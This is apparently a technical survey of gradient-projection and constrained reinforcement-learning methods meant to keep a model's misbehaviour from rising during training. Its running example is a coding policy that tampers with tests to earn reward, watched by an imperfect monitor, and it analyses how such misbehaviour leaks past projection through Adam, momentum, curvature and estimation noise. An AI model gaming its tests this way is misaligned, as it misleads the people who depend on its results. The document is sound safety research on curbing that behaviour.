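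Adam causes the second leak because it multiplies each entry of the gradient by a different factor, which does not preserve right angles. For example, g' = (1, 1) is at right angles to m = (1, −1). If Adam's factors are 1 and 0.1, the applied update is (1, 0.1), and its inner product with m is 0.9.

Measurements of this leak vary widely:

- Chen and colleagues found that 3.6–4.7% of the length of the Adam-scaled gradient lay in the subspace they had removed, about 86% less than without projection.
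- Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, projected the gradients of adapters in a model that plans a car's path before passing them to a version of Adam, and about 10% of the resulting update to one set of adapter weights leaked into the protected subspace.
- Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, found that 69% of the total weight change ended up in directions they had meant to protect.

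The size of the protected region probably explains much of the difference. Chavan and colleagues protected 99% of the singular directions on both the input and the output side of each matrix. That leaves roughly one dimension in 10,000 free, so almost any disturbance will fall in the protected part. An engineer who removes one direction, or ten, is closer to the case Chen and colleagues studied. Even in that case, about 14% of the unwanted share remained, roughly what projection would leave if the estimate's cosine with the true m were 0.93.

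Momentum is the third way harmful movement can get past the projection. Optimizers usually step along a running average of past gradients, and a common setting keeps 90% of the old average at each step. Suppose the average is (1, 1) when the engineer turns on projection against m = (1, 0), and every new projected gradient is (0, 1). The next step is (0.9, 1), which still has 90% of the harmful component, and after ten steps 35% remains. In total, the leftover harmful movement equals that of nine unprojected steps.

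In reinforcement learning, m changes as the policy does, so the momentum average always contains gradients projected against an older m, which can give the update a component along the current m. This would not happen if m were fixed and the engineer projected every gradient from the start, because an average of vectors at right angles to m is also at right angles to m.

### Where to apply the projection

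Yu and colleagues suggest passing the edited gradient to Adam or a momentum optimizer instead of the original. This is convenient, and small leaks matter little when the goal is to lower the summed loss. With a safety constraint, however, both of the optimizer's leaks can affect the update.

Chavan and colleagues compared the alternatives on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it for 60 Adam steps to complete eight short phrases and measured how much its loss rose on four unrelated sentences.

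| Where they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient before Adam, and the step after it | 0% | 3.28 |
| Step only, after Adam | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the finished step worked best. Projecting both the gradient and the finished step did worse, probably because Adam then based its size estimates on the small projected gradient and took oversized steps in the remaining directions. The test was tiny and the protected region was extreme, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a single misbehaviour direction. Projecting last will still make the applied step perpendicular to the current m, whatever the optimizer has done.

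Projecting last has a drawback of its own, which is that the step may no longer raise the reward. Let g = (1, 3) and m = (1, 1), with Adam's factors again 1 and 0.1. Adam proposes u = (1, 0.3). Ordinary projection turns this into (0.35, −0.35), which leaves M alone but changes the reward at a rate of −0.7. The engineer can avoid this by applying Adam's factors to the subtracted vector as well. Writing D for the scaling,

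u' = u − (u·m / m·Dm) Dm.

In the example, Dm = (1, 0.1) and u' is about (−0.18, 0.18), which is still at right angles to m. The reward now rises at a rate of about 0.36. Without momentum, this version cannot lower the reward to first order.

The restoring term also belongs after Adam. *AdamO* (2026), which describes an optimizer for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, shows why with a different correction term. If the correction goes through Adam, a single large value inflates the running estimates of gradient size and distorts later task steps. Suppose the task gradient is always 1, a single correction adds 100, and Adam keeps 99.9% of its squared-size estimate at each step. The estimate jumps from 1 to about 11. Once the spike has faded from the momentum average, task steps are still about a third of their normal size, and after 1,000 steps they have recovered to just under half.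 *AdamO* instead adds the correction separately and caps its length at a fixed fraction of the length of Adam's step.

Putting these pieces together, one update looks like this:

1. Pass the full task gradient to the optimizer and work out the change it would make to the weights, including momentum, scaling and weight decay (a small pull of every weight towards zero).
2. Compute the inner product of that change with the current m. If it is positive, subtract the multiple of Dm that brings it to zero.
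3. Add the restoring term, with a cap on its length.
4. Change the weights, and log the inner product of the applied change with m.

This procedure stops the leaks from Adam and momentum, but not the leak from curvature. To address that one, the engineer needs short steps, an up-to-date m and a large enough restoring term.

Holding g and m at the same time takes memory because each has one number per parameter. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid storing full gradients for every objective. They apply PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad separately to each bucket, a block of parameters that distributed training already processes as a unit. They also found that conflicts between languages were concentrated in certain layers.

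One-sided projection can also be applied to each bucket separately. If no bucket's update has a positive inner product with its part of m, the sum over buckets is not positive either, so the first-order guarantee holds for the whole model. This sacrifices at least as much task improvement as a single global projection, because a bucket that lowers misbehaviour can no longer offset one that raises it.

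## Where projected training stops

One-sided projection stops moving the model once it removes the whole of g. During a conflict, this happens only if g and m point in exactly the same direction. Without a conflict, the rule leaves g alone, so training stops only where g is zero. One equation covers both cases:

g = λm, with λ at least 0.

If λ is zero, the reward has levelled off regardless of the constraint. If λ is positive, the reward could still rise, but every small step that raises it also raises misbehaviour.

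Such a point is Pareto stationary, and it meets the first-order condition for the problem "maximise R without raising M above its present level". Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the extra reward that allowing one more unit of M would give. That level is wherever M stood when the last conflict began, plus any increase that has leaked through the projection since then, and not a limit that anyone chose.

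### End points in the worked example

In the worked example, R = −½[(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²] and M = ½x². For x between 0 and 2 the gradients conflict, and one-sided projection removes all movement in x while y rises to 1. Training from (1, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training from (0.5, 0) ends at (0.5, 1). A penalty of weight w leads to x = 2/(1 + w) and y = 1 from any starting point. The two projected runs therefore end at the penalty solutions for w = 1 and w = 3.

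PCGrad and MGDA also lower x on the way. With very small steps, PCGrad's path from (1, 0) follows the curve (1 − y)² = x² + 4x − 4, which reaches y = 1 at x = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. MGDA lowers x by exactly 0.25 from either starting point.

| Rule (small steps) | End point from (1, 0) | R there | M there | End point from (0.5, 0) | Matching penalty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 and 0 |
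| Penalty, w = 1 | (1, 1) | −0.50 | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| One-sided projection | (1, 1) | −0.50 | 0.50 | (0.5, 1) | 1 and 3 |
| PCGrad | (0.83, 1) | −0.69 | 0.34 | (0.43, 1) | 1.4 and 3.6 |
| MGDA | (0.75, 1) | −0.78 | 0.28 | (0.25, 1) | 1.7 and 7 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (1, 1) | −0.50 | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| One-sided with restoring term | near (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | near (0, 1) | no finite weight |

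All of these end points are Pareto optimal, or very nearly so, and the rules differ only in which trade-off they reach. CAGrad does not take the starting level of misbehaviour into account, and from (0.5, 0) it ends with M at four times its starting value.

A start at (−1, 0) shows how arbitrary the inherited level of misbehaviour can be. M is 0.5 there, the same as at (1, 0), but the two objectives agree while x is negative, so the rule doesn't change g. With η = 0.1, x goes from −1 to −0.7, −0.43, −0.19 and 0.03, where projection stops it from moving further. This run ends with almost no misbehaviour and a reward of −1.94, while the run from (1, 0) keeps all of its misbehaviour and ends with a reward of −0.5.

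In the coding example, the inherited level is much more useful. Correct and tampered answers each start at 10% of answers and earn the same reward, so unedited training ends with tampering in half of all answers. With one-sided projection, an exact m and small steps, tampering stays at 10% until correct programs reach 56%. The conflict then ends, and further training slowly reduces tampering to about 5% by the time only 3% of answers are wrong.

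This result depends on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose again that it also flags half of the correct programs. The flagged rate then starts at 15%, and projection keeps it from rising. Correct programs can therefore never exceed 30% of answers, even if tampering disappears, and training stalls with most problems unsolved. The earlier calculation showed that false alarms slow learning at each step, but they also limit how much the model can learn in total.

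### With a restoring term

A restoring term changes where training ends. During a conflict the step is g' − ρm, and g' and m can't cancel because they are at right angles. In the worked example, x keeps shrinking towards zero for any positive ρ. If noise carries x below zero, the conflict disappears and the next step raises x by about 2η, so training hovers near (0, 1). The size of ρ affects only how fast x shrinks. With η = 0.1, x halves in about 14 steps at ρ = 0.5 and in about 700 at ρ = 0.01.

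This gives safety absolute priority. *Careful with that Scalpel* (2024) treats the same kind of goal as a bilevel problem, in which training minimises a main objective (here M) and then optimises an auxiliary one (here R) among the main objective's minima. Dynamic Barrier, an earlier algorithm that uses a similar projection, provably solves the bilevel problem.

Absolute priority is probably more than most engineers want, since it means giving up any amount of reward for any reduction in M. With the monitor that flags half of the correct programs, the flagged rate reaches zero only when every program the model writes is wrong. A real run may end long before that. In the coding policy, |m|² shrinks roughly with the square of the flagged rate, so each tenfold cut in that rate takes the restoring term about ten times as long as the one before.

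### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Yu and colleagues proved their main convergence theorem for PCGrad with two losses. It assumes that both are convex and differentiable, that the gradient of their sum is Lipschitz with constant L (it changes by at most L times the distance moved), and that the step size is at most 1/L. Under these assumptions, training converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

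The worked example meets these assumptions, and PCGrad reaches the second outcome. The summed loss, −R + M, has its minimum of 1 at (1, 1). The run from (1, 0) starts with x at its optimal value, moves away from it and stops at (0.83, 1), where the summed loss is 1.03.

The proof also explains why progress can slow down well before the stop. During a conflict, each step lowers the summed loss by at least

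½η|g − m|² sin²φ,

where φ is the angle between g and m. A second result drops convexity and promises only a nearly stationary point of the sum, provided that the loss gradients stay clear of exact opposition. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/sin²φ, which is about 5 when the cosine of g and m is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. Yu and colleagues argue that minibatch noise makes exact opposition unlikely in practice, and they did not see slow convergence in their experiments. But noise only keeps the update from being exactly zero. It doesn't give the update a useful direction.

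*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) calls the same behaviour under-optimization. It compares each method with plain training on the unweighted sum of the losses. For the losses −R and M, plain training can stop only where g = m, so λ = 1. MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point. PCGrad with two tasks can stop wherever the loss gradients are exactly opposed, which allows any positive λ. Both methods can stop at every stationary point of the sum and at many other points.

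Kurin and colleagues suggest that stopping short may be useful because it can reduce overfitting. They also give a simple diagnostic, the length of the summed gradient, which stayed large for MGDA late in one of their training runs. In the worked example, this length is 0.34 instead of zero at PCGrad's end point. For a safety constraint, λ = 1 has no special status, because the value of λ depends on the units of M. The difficulty is that the engineer didn't choose λ and may not know its value.

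MGDA has the cleanest guarantee. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains that, with exact gradients, MGDA improves every objective at once until it reaches a Pareto stationary point, where it stops. Hu and colleagues measure the distance from Pareto stationarity by the length of the shortest weighted average of the loss gradients. For smooth losses that are bounded below, they show that the smallest distance seen in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving it takes up to four times as many steps. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) extends the convergence result to a looser smoothness condition.

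If the losses are convex, Hu and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate of 1/T, measured by how far some weighted sum of the losses is above its minimum. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Their values depend on the path training takes, so an engineer can't use the theorem to aim for a particular trade-off.

CAGrad's convergence guarantee depends on c. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients of the individual losses and their average are Lipschitz, that the average loss is bounded below, and that the step size is small enough. If c is below 1, the squared gradient norm of the average loss, summed over all steps, is at most a constant divided by 1 − c². CAGrad therefore approaches a stationary point of the average loss, though not necessarily a minimum. The bound is about five times looser at c = 0.9 than at c = 0. If c is 1 or more, Liu and colleagues show only that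 CAGrad's fixed points are Pareto stationary, and Hu and colleagues add a 1/√T convergence rate.

A more general theorem from Hu and colleagues covers one-sided projection. It applies to updates that replace any weighted average of the loss gradients with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of them. These updates approach Pareto stationarity at the 1/√T rate, again with exact gradients, smooth losses and a suitable step size. One-sided projection is the case that puts all the weight on the reward loss.

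With three or more objectives, PCGrad loses this protection. Hu and colleagues construct three gradients where PCGrad's combined update conflicts with one of them, and they question whether a general convergence proof is possible.

### Why Pareto stationarity is a weak promise

A model that rarely misbehaves is close to Pareto stationary before it learns anything. The distance measure cannot exceed the length of m, because one of the allowed averages puts all the weight on the safety loss. In the early coding policy, with tampering at 10%, m has a length of 0.12. At a tampering rate of 0.1%, the length would be about 0.001, even if the model solved no problems. A small value of the measure therefore provides very little information about R when misbehavior is rare, which is the situation a safety constraint is meant to preserve.

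The worked example has a related trap at (0, 0), where m is zero. MGDA stops there at once, although moving to (0, 1) would raise the reward from −2.5 to −2 without changing M, which doesn't depend on y. *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu and Yu, 2025) shows that Pareto stationarity has limitations when some objectives depend on only some of the variables, and proposes a refined condition that accounts for this. One-sided projection escapes from (0, 0) because of the curvature leak, and with η = 0.1 it ends at (0.2, 1).

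Non-convex problems can have much worse stopping points. Take a model with one parameter x, and let

R = −½(x − 3)² and M = x²(3 − x)².

Both objectives are best at x = 3, but M has a hump between 0 and 3. At x = 0.1 the gradients conflict, and with only one parameter, projection removes the entire step. Training stays there, with a reward of −4.2 and misbehaviour of 0.08, although x = 3 is better on both measures. A penalty with a weight below about 0.44 lets the model cross the hump and reach x = 3.

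M rises to about 5 along the way. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the constraint. An engineer who cares only about the finished model can tolerate some tampering during training in a sealed environment. Projection allows none at any step, and this stricter requirement can produce a worse final model.

Experiments also show that methods with the same guarantee can produce models of different quality. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict income level while reducing two measures of unfairness between groups. MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy, with unfairness scores of 61.0% and 7.6%. Projecting the average gradient onto the set of non-conflicting directions did better on all three measures, with 79.0% accuracy and unfairness scores of 54.0% and 6.2%. Training used smoothed versions of the fairness measures, so these results do not prove that MGDA's end point was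 dominated on the training objectives.

### How noise moves the end point

All the guarantees so far assume exact gradients. With sampled gradients, one-sided projection may not stop before the reward's own maximum. Suppose that, at a point where g = λm, the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true m, and its error is independent at every step. The errors at right angles to m average out, but a fraction 1 − c² of g remains along m. Training therefore slowly increases both reward and misbehaviour.

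In the worked example with c = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the average x after 100 steps from (1, 0) is 1.85. Misbehaviour has risen from 0.5 to about 1.7 and continues towards 2, the level that unedited training reaches. Noise in g lowers misbehaviour slightly, because the rule removes upward fluctuations along m and keeps downward ones. In a large model, however, very little of that noise usually lies along any single direction.

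A restoring term stops the creep, but it no longer gives absolute priority. If the estimate of m is right on average, the two drifts balance where (1 − c²)g = ρm, which is the solution for a penalty of weight

ρ/(1 − c²).

With ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this weight is about 2.6, and the worked example ends near x = 0.55 instead of zero. At c = 0.99, the weight is about 25. The accuracy of the estimate therefore helps set the trade-off between reward and misbehaviour, though the engineer may think of it only as a measurement issue.

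Averaging the safety gradient over several steps increases c. *Careful with that Scalpel* does this by computing its projection from a moving average of the main objective's gradient. If m stayed fixed, averaging ten batches would cut the surviving share from 19% to about 2%. The gain will be smaller in reinforcement learning, where m changes with the policy.

Noise also causes problems for other rules. MGDA calculates its weights nonlinearly, so unbiased gradient estimates can still give a biased update. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* describes a 2022 analysis of how MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad can fail to converge with stochastic gradients. In a two-parameter demonstration in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023), with random noise added to each gradient, PCGrad and CAGrad failed to reach the Pareto optimal set in some cases, and ordinary gradient descent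 could also get stuck.

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, show that avoiding conflict more faithfully can make a model worse on new data. They study a version of MGDA that adjusts the objectives' weights gradually, using two independent samples at each step to avoid bias. A setting controls how fast the weights change. At zero the method is ordinary training with fixed weights, and at large values it behaves like MGDA. They then track three errors:

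- Optimization error is the distance from Pareto stationarity on the training data.
- Generalization error is the gap between that distance and the distance on new data.
- Conflict-avoidance error is the difference between the average update and the one that MGDA would take with exact gradients.

In the non-convex case, more training steps reduce the first error but increase the second. With the best settings, Chen and colleagues bound the total error on new data by a multiple of n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples. Fixed weights achieve the same rate. But if the conflict-avoidance error must also shrink to zero, the weights have to change faster, and the bound weakens to n^(−1/10). Halving the bound requires 64 times as much data at the n^(−1/6) rate and 1,024 times as much at the n^(−1/10) rate. For strongly convex losses, the corresponding rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/6).

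These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that every conflict-avoiding method needs that much data. The analysis also concerns MGDA and similar methods, and it assumes a fixed training set, while reinforcement learning trains on fresh responses from the policy. It applies more directly to parts of safety training that use a fixed set, such as a safety loss computed on a pool of trusted examples.

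Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, analyze how much a small error in the gradients can change MGDA's update. In the worst case, the change grows with the square root of the error, so an error of 0.01 can cause a change on the order of 0.1. If the gradients are well separated, the change is at most proportional to the error. With two objectives, the unstable case arises when the loss gradients nearly coincide, which is the opposite of a strong conflict. Huang and Chen's method, MoRe, detects this case and switches to fixed weights.

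MoRe's squared distance from Pareto stationarity shrinks as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, while Huang and Chen list T^(−1/4) for the standard stochastic version of MGDA. Both rates require batches that grow in proportion to the step number, so T steps use on the order of T² samples. In terms of N samples, MoRe's rate is about N^(−1/2), while MoCo+, another method in the same comparison, achieves N^(−2/3) with batches of constant size. Growing batches would take a lot of compute for language models, which have to generate every response.

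Some of the gap between MoRe and the standard method may also come from a loose analysis. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) gives an AI-generated proof of a better convergence rate for the standard method with linearly growing batches, without the earlier assumption that the gradients are bounded.

### Results for reinforcement learning

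Convergence results for reinforcement learning have to account for training data that change with the policy. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse MOCHA, an actor-critic method in which a second model, the critic, predicts future reward to guide the policy's updates. MOCHA combines MGDA with a weighted Chebyshev objective, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall among the objectives. Changing the weights steers training towards different Pareto stationary policies. With suitable learning rates, the number of samples needed to come within ε of Pareto stationarity grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

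Hairi and colleagues aim for Pareto stationarity because finding even a weakly Pareto optimal policy is NP-hard in non-convex problems. Their proof assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions;
- a policy that is continuously differentiable in its parameters;
- a sequence of states that, under every setting of the parameters, can reach any state from any other and does not get locked into a fixed cycle;
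- a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features.

These conditions suit a continuing task such as recommending short videos, the task used in the experiments. They are a poor match for language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic. The differentiability assumption still applies, since a language model's response probabilities normally change smoothly with its parameters.

*Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not use MGDA. The user chooses a function that combines the average rewards into one number, and the policy gradient method tries to increase that number. With K objectives, reducing the expected length of the function's gradient to ε takes on the order of K⁴/ε⁴ samples. Reusing information from earlier gradients to reduce noise lowers this to K³/ε³. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 16 without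 this reuse and by 8 with it. Because the user chooses the function, the guarantee applies to a known trade-off, as with a penalty, and does not extend to projection.

*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) rejects an exhaustive search over weights as impractical. Its method follows a direction that improves all objectives until it finds a Pareto stationary policy. As with MGDA, the path of the search determines the final trade-off unless a later step moves the policy along the set of trade-offs.

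The result closest to language-model training comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*. They train language models that call external tools, with one reward for task performance and another for making few calls. In the second stage of training, they rank a group of attempts at the same question, placing one attempt below another if it is no better on either reward and worse on at least one. GRPO then uses scores based on these ranks instead of a weighted reward.

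Li and colleagues prove that this stage converges to points where no small step improves every objective. The proof requires each average reward to have a Lipschitz gradient. It also requires learning rates that shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant learning rate does not meet the learning-rate condition, and the theorem covers plain gradient updates without Adam's rescaling.

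Using ranks raises a further doubt, because a rank shows which attempt did better but not by how much. Suppose one kind of answer always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 1.1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second kind wins most comparisons, but its average reward is only 0.66. An update that improves ranks can therefore lower an average reward, and a point where training on ranks stops need not be Pareto stationary for the average rewards. This particular problem does not arise when answers are simply scored as right or wrong.

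No theorem from this group covers the full combination of one-sided projection, GRPO and Adam, so an engineer who uses it has to check the run directly.

### Recognising a premature stop

The usual signs of a premature stop are a flat reward curve, a large g and a small g'. The ratio |g'|/|g| equals sin φ during a conflict, so a ratio of 0.1 means the cosine between g and m is 0.995 and projection removes 99% of the reward gain per step. If g is small as well, the constraint is probably not responsible. The policy may have reached a maximum, or every response in a group may be earning the same reward, which leaves no reward differences for GRPO to learn from. If g' is large and the reward is still flat, the cause may be noise, a learning rate that is too high or distortion by Adam.

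Raw gradient lengths can hide the pattern. Suppose the true g has length 1 and points exactly along m, and sampling noise adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The measured g then has a length of about 10.05 before projection and 10 after it. Training appears to be continuing, although the true g' is zero.

To avoid this, the engineer can compute g' separately on two halves of the batch, using the same estimate of m for both, and take the inner product of the results. This product estimates |g'|² and can fall to zero, because the independent noise in the two halves averages out. The same calculation without the projection estimates |g|². Single estimates may still be noisy, so it makes sense to average them over many steps.

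For a more direct test, the engineer can copy the model at the plateau and train the copy for a few steps without projection. If reward and misbehaviour both start to rise, the constraint was preventing further gains in reward. This does not show whether the plateau is a good trade-off or a trap like the hump in M, with a better model on the far side. To find out, the engineer can restart from several earlier checkpoints, or train another copy with a light penalty instead of projection, and see whether any run ends with more reward than the plateau model without more misbehaviour.

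The log should also include λ, which the engineer can estimate as g·m/|m|². This is the penalty weight that would have stopped training at the same point, and the rate at which reward would rise there if the limit on M were loosened. At (0.5, 1) in the worked example, λ is 3, so allowing M to rise by 0.01 would increase reward by about 0.03. Noise in m inflates |m|² and makes the estimate of λ too small, so this calculation also needs separate half-batches. Even the corrected estimate will be unreliable when flagged responses are very rare.

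## Keeping misbehaviour under a fixed limit

An engineer who wants tampering to stay below 2% can make that number part of the problem. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy that maximises R(θ) subject to

M(θ) ≤ b,

where b is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Most research on this problem comes from robotics, where a policy takes many actions in each episode. R and M are then the expected totals of reward and cost over the episode, usually with later steps counting for less. If a whole response counts as one action, the earlier definitions of R and M still apply.

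One-sided projection does not use the limit b. It holds M at its current level during a conflict. Suppose the limit in the worked example is 0.125, so x can be at most 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), projection keeps M at 0.5, four times the limit. Starting from (0.2, 0), it keeps M at 0.02 and ends with a reward of −1.62, although a reward of −1.125 is possible within the limit. From either start, a constrained method should reach (0.5, 1), where the multiplier λ is 3.

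### Learning the penalty weight

Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, train on R − λ(M − b) and learn λ along the way:

1. Sample responses and estimate M, g and m.
2. Update the model: θ ← θ + η(g − λm).
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + κ(M − b)).

The multiplier λ grows while M is over the limit b and shrinks while M is under it. It stops changing only when M equals b, or when λ has reached zero and M stays under b without a penalty.

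λ reflects the sum of past violations, so it reacts late. We can see this in the worked example by starting at (1, 0) with λ = 0 and η = 0.1. With κ = 0.1, M climbs from 0.5 to 0.97 before the penalty is large enough to bring it down, and it is still about a fifth over the limit after 200 steps. With κ = 5, λ quickly rises to 6.5, more than twice the right value. M drops to 0.04, then drifts back up to slightly over the limit before it settles.

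*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the usual update as integral control, the part of a feedback controller that responds to accumulated error. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. In the worked example with κ = 5, adding K(M − b) to the penalty weight removes the oscillation near the limit once K is above about 12.

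*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses such a controller to keep customer-service language models within a budget for costs such as excessive compensation. Because its formula adds all three terms to the previous λ, the "proportional" term becomes the ordinary multiplier update and the "derivative" term provides the damping.

For some models, no value of λ gives the best policy within the limit. If an engineer could mix policies freely, using one on some episodes and another on the rest, average reward and average cost would change in proportion to the mix, so a suitable λ would exist under mild conditions. A single network may be unable to reproduce the mixture. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which uses GRPO and learned multipliers to train language models to write database queries, proves that the resulting gap depends mainly on how closely the model can approximate an arbitrary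 policy.

A threshold can also need as much tuning as a penalty. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while a language model's cost was above the threshold and fell once it was below. The final stage took only 20 training steps, starting from a model already trained with λ = 2. But the cost was a score from another model, and the experimenters set the threshold to 1.495 because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. A 2% limit on tampering has a clearer meaning, provided the monitor is accurate.

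### Switching between reward and cost

Primal methods don't use λ. *CRPO* (2020) steps along g when the estimated cost is within the limit and along −m otherwise. Its proven bound on constraint violation shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, compared with 1/T^(1/4) for an earlier primal-dual method. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many steps with *CRPO* and sixteen times as many with the earlier method.

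Switching can oscillate even with perfect estimates. From (1, 0) in the worked example, seven cost steps bring M down to 0.11. The next reward step raises it to 0.20. After that, undoing each reward step takes two or three cost steps, and M peaks at 0.21. With very small steps, there would be three cost steps for every reward step, a ratio equal to the multiplier of 3. Harmless learning also slows down, because y moves only on the reward steps.

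### Soft switching with gradient surgery

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made what appears to be the first direct transfer of gradient surgery to this problem. Their method, PCRPO, puts a band around the limit, with upper slack h⁺ and lower slack h⁻, which is zero or negative:

1. If M is above b + h⁺, step along −m.
2. If M is below b + h⁻, step along g.
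3. Inside the band, step along ½(g' − m') during a conflict and ½(g − m) otherwise.

If h⁺ is infinite and h⁻ is zero, training never takes a pure cost step. If h⁺ is zero and h⁻ is minus infinity, it never takes a pure reward step. (The paper's main text swaps these two cases, but its algorithm and experiments use the version given here.)

Inside the band, PCRPO takes the same step as PCGrad but at half the length. Gu and colleagues present PCRPO as an improvement on gradient surgery (PCGrad), but they describe gradient surgery as editing only the safety gradient, when it edits both gradients. Their comparison on a humanoid robot learning to stand up is therefore between PCGrad and a rule that gives priority to the reward. PCRPO did better on both reward and cost.

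Because PCGrad stops wherever g and m are parallel, training can end anywhere in the band, including above the limit. With b = 0.125 and a slack of 0.05 on each side, five cost steps from (1, 1) bring M to 0.174, where training stops, about 40% over the limit. Shrinking the band to zero during training avoids this. On a walking robot with a cost limit of 40, a fixed slack of 20 left the cost at the edge of the band, while a shrinking slack brought it to the limit with good reward.

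The convergence result is weaker than its description. With exact gradients that change smoothly and a small enough learning rate, each combined step during a conflict raises the sum R − M by at least

(η/8) sin²φ (3|g|² + 3|m|² − 2|g||m| cos φ),

where φ is again the angle between g and m. Gu and colleagues conclude that training converges to the optimum. But this bound, like the one that Yu and colleagues proved for PCGrad, falls to zero as the gradients line up, so training can stop short of the best sum. The theorem also says nothing about M ending below b.

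The experiments compared PCRPO with CRPO on Safety-MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks built for the study. For a walking robot, the reward was based on speed and the cost on energy use, with a cost limit of 40 and a slack of 5. For a humanoid, the reward was based on height and the cost on effort and forces on its body, with a cost limit of 1,200 and a slack of 300. PCRPO earned more reward at lower cost than CRPO on both tasks. However, training ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so these runs show recovery from unconstrained training rather than safety throughout.

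On the existing Omnisafe benchmark, a robot paid a cost of 1 for every time step spent above a speed threshold. Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian over 10 million steps:

- On the one-legged hopper, with a limit of 25, PCRPO earned the most reward and kept to the limit. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did not keep to it.
- On the four-legged ant, with a limit of 0.5, PCRPO and PCPO both kept to the limit, and PCRPO earned more reward. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian again exceeded the limit.

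The results appear as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but the slack differed from task to task, so it still needs some tuning.

### Moving towards the limit from either side

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the band with a pull towards the limit. Their update, published in August 2026, is

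d = g' − ρ(M − b) m/|m|,

where g' is the projected task gradient, computed even when there is no conflict. Above the limit, the second term lowers M. Below it, the same term raises M.

A theorem motivates the upward push. If every policy that maximises reward alone breaks the limit, then every policy that earns the most reward within the limit misbehaves exactly as much as the limit allows. If one misbehaved less, an engineer could mix in a little of a higher-reward policy and gain reward while staying under the limit.

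With exact gradients and shrinking step sizes, M converges to b from either side. Over a fixed run of T steps, the average squared distance from b is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the typical distance can take 16 times as many steps. The proof requires m to stay bounded away from zero, so it doesn't cover a model that almost never misbehaves.

The upward push is a bad idea for test tampering. If a model tampers on 0.5% of problems and the limit is 2%, the update trains it to tamper more, even if that lowers reward. Fan and colleagues tested the method on one task, in which a simulated robot travels to a goal while avoiding hazards. The method got more reward than CRPO and another method, ESPO, and stayed closer to the cost limit. They also score each method by its distance from the limit, so unused room counts as an error, which makes sense for an energy budget but not for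 tampering.

Safe gradient flow lets M rise only when the reward gradient already points that way. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, choose the vector d closest to g that satisfies

m·d + (β/2)|d|² ≤ α(b − M).

The constant α sets how quickly M may use up the remaining room, and the β term keeps a margin for curvature and estimation error. With β = 0, the solution is

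d = g − max(0, [g·m − α(b − M)] / |m|²) m.

At M = b, this method is one-sided projection. It subtracts less, or nothing, when M is below the limit, and enough to bring M down when M is above it. In the worked example with α = 1, the first direction from (1, 0) is (−0.375, 1). With η = 0.1, each step removes about a tenth of the excess over the limit, and training ends at (0.5, 1). For an engineer who already uses projection, this is a small code change and seems the most natural way to add a limit.

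Mestres and colleagues prove convergence to points that meet the first-order conditions for the constrained problem. They also show how many episodes are enough for each new policy to stay within the limit with a chosen probability. Over 1,500 updates with one constraint, a 95% chance of never breaking the limit requires setting the failure parameter for each update to about 0.00002. The number of episodes in the bound grows slightly faster than the number of model parameters, so the guarantee is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

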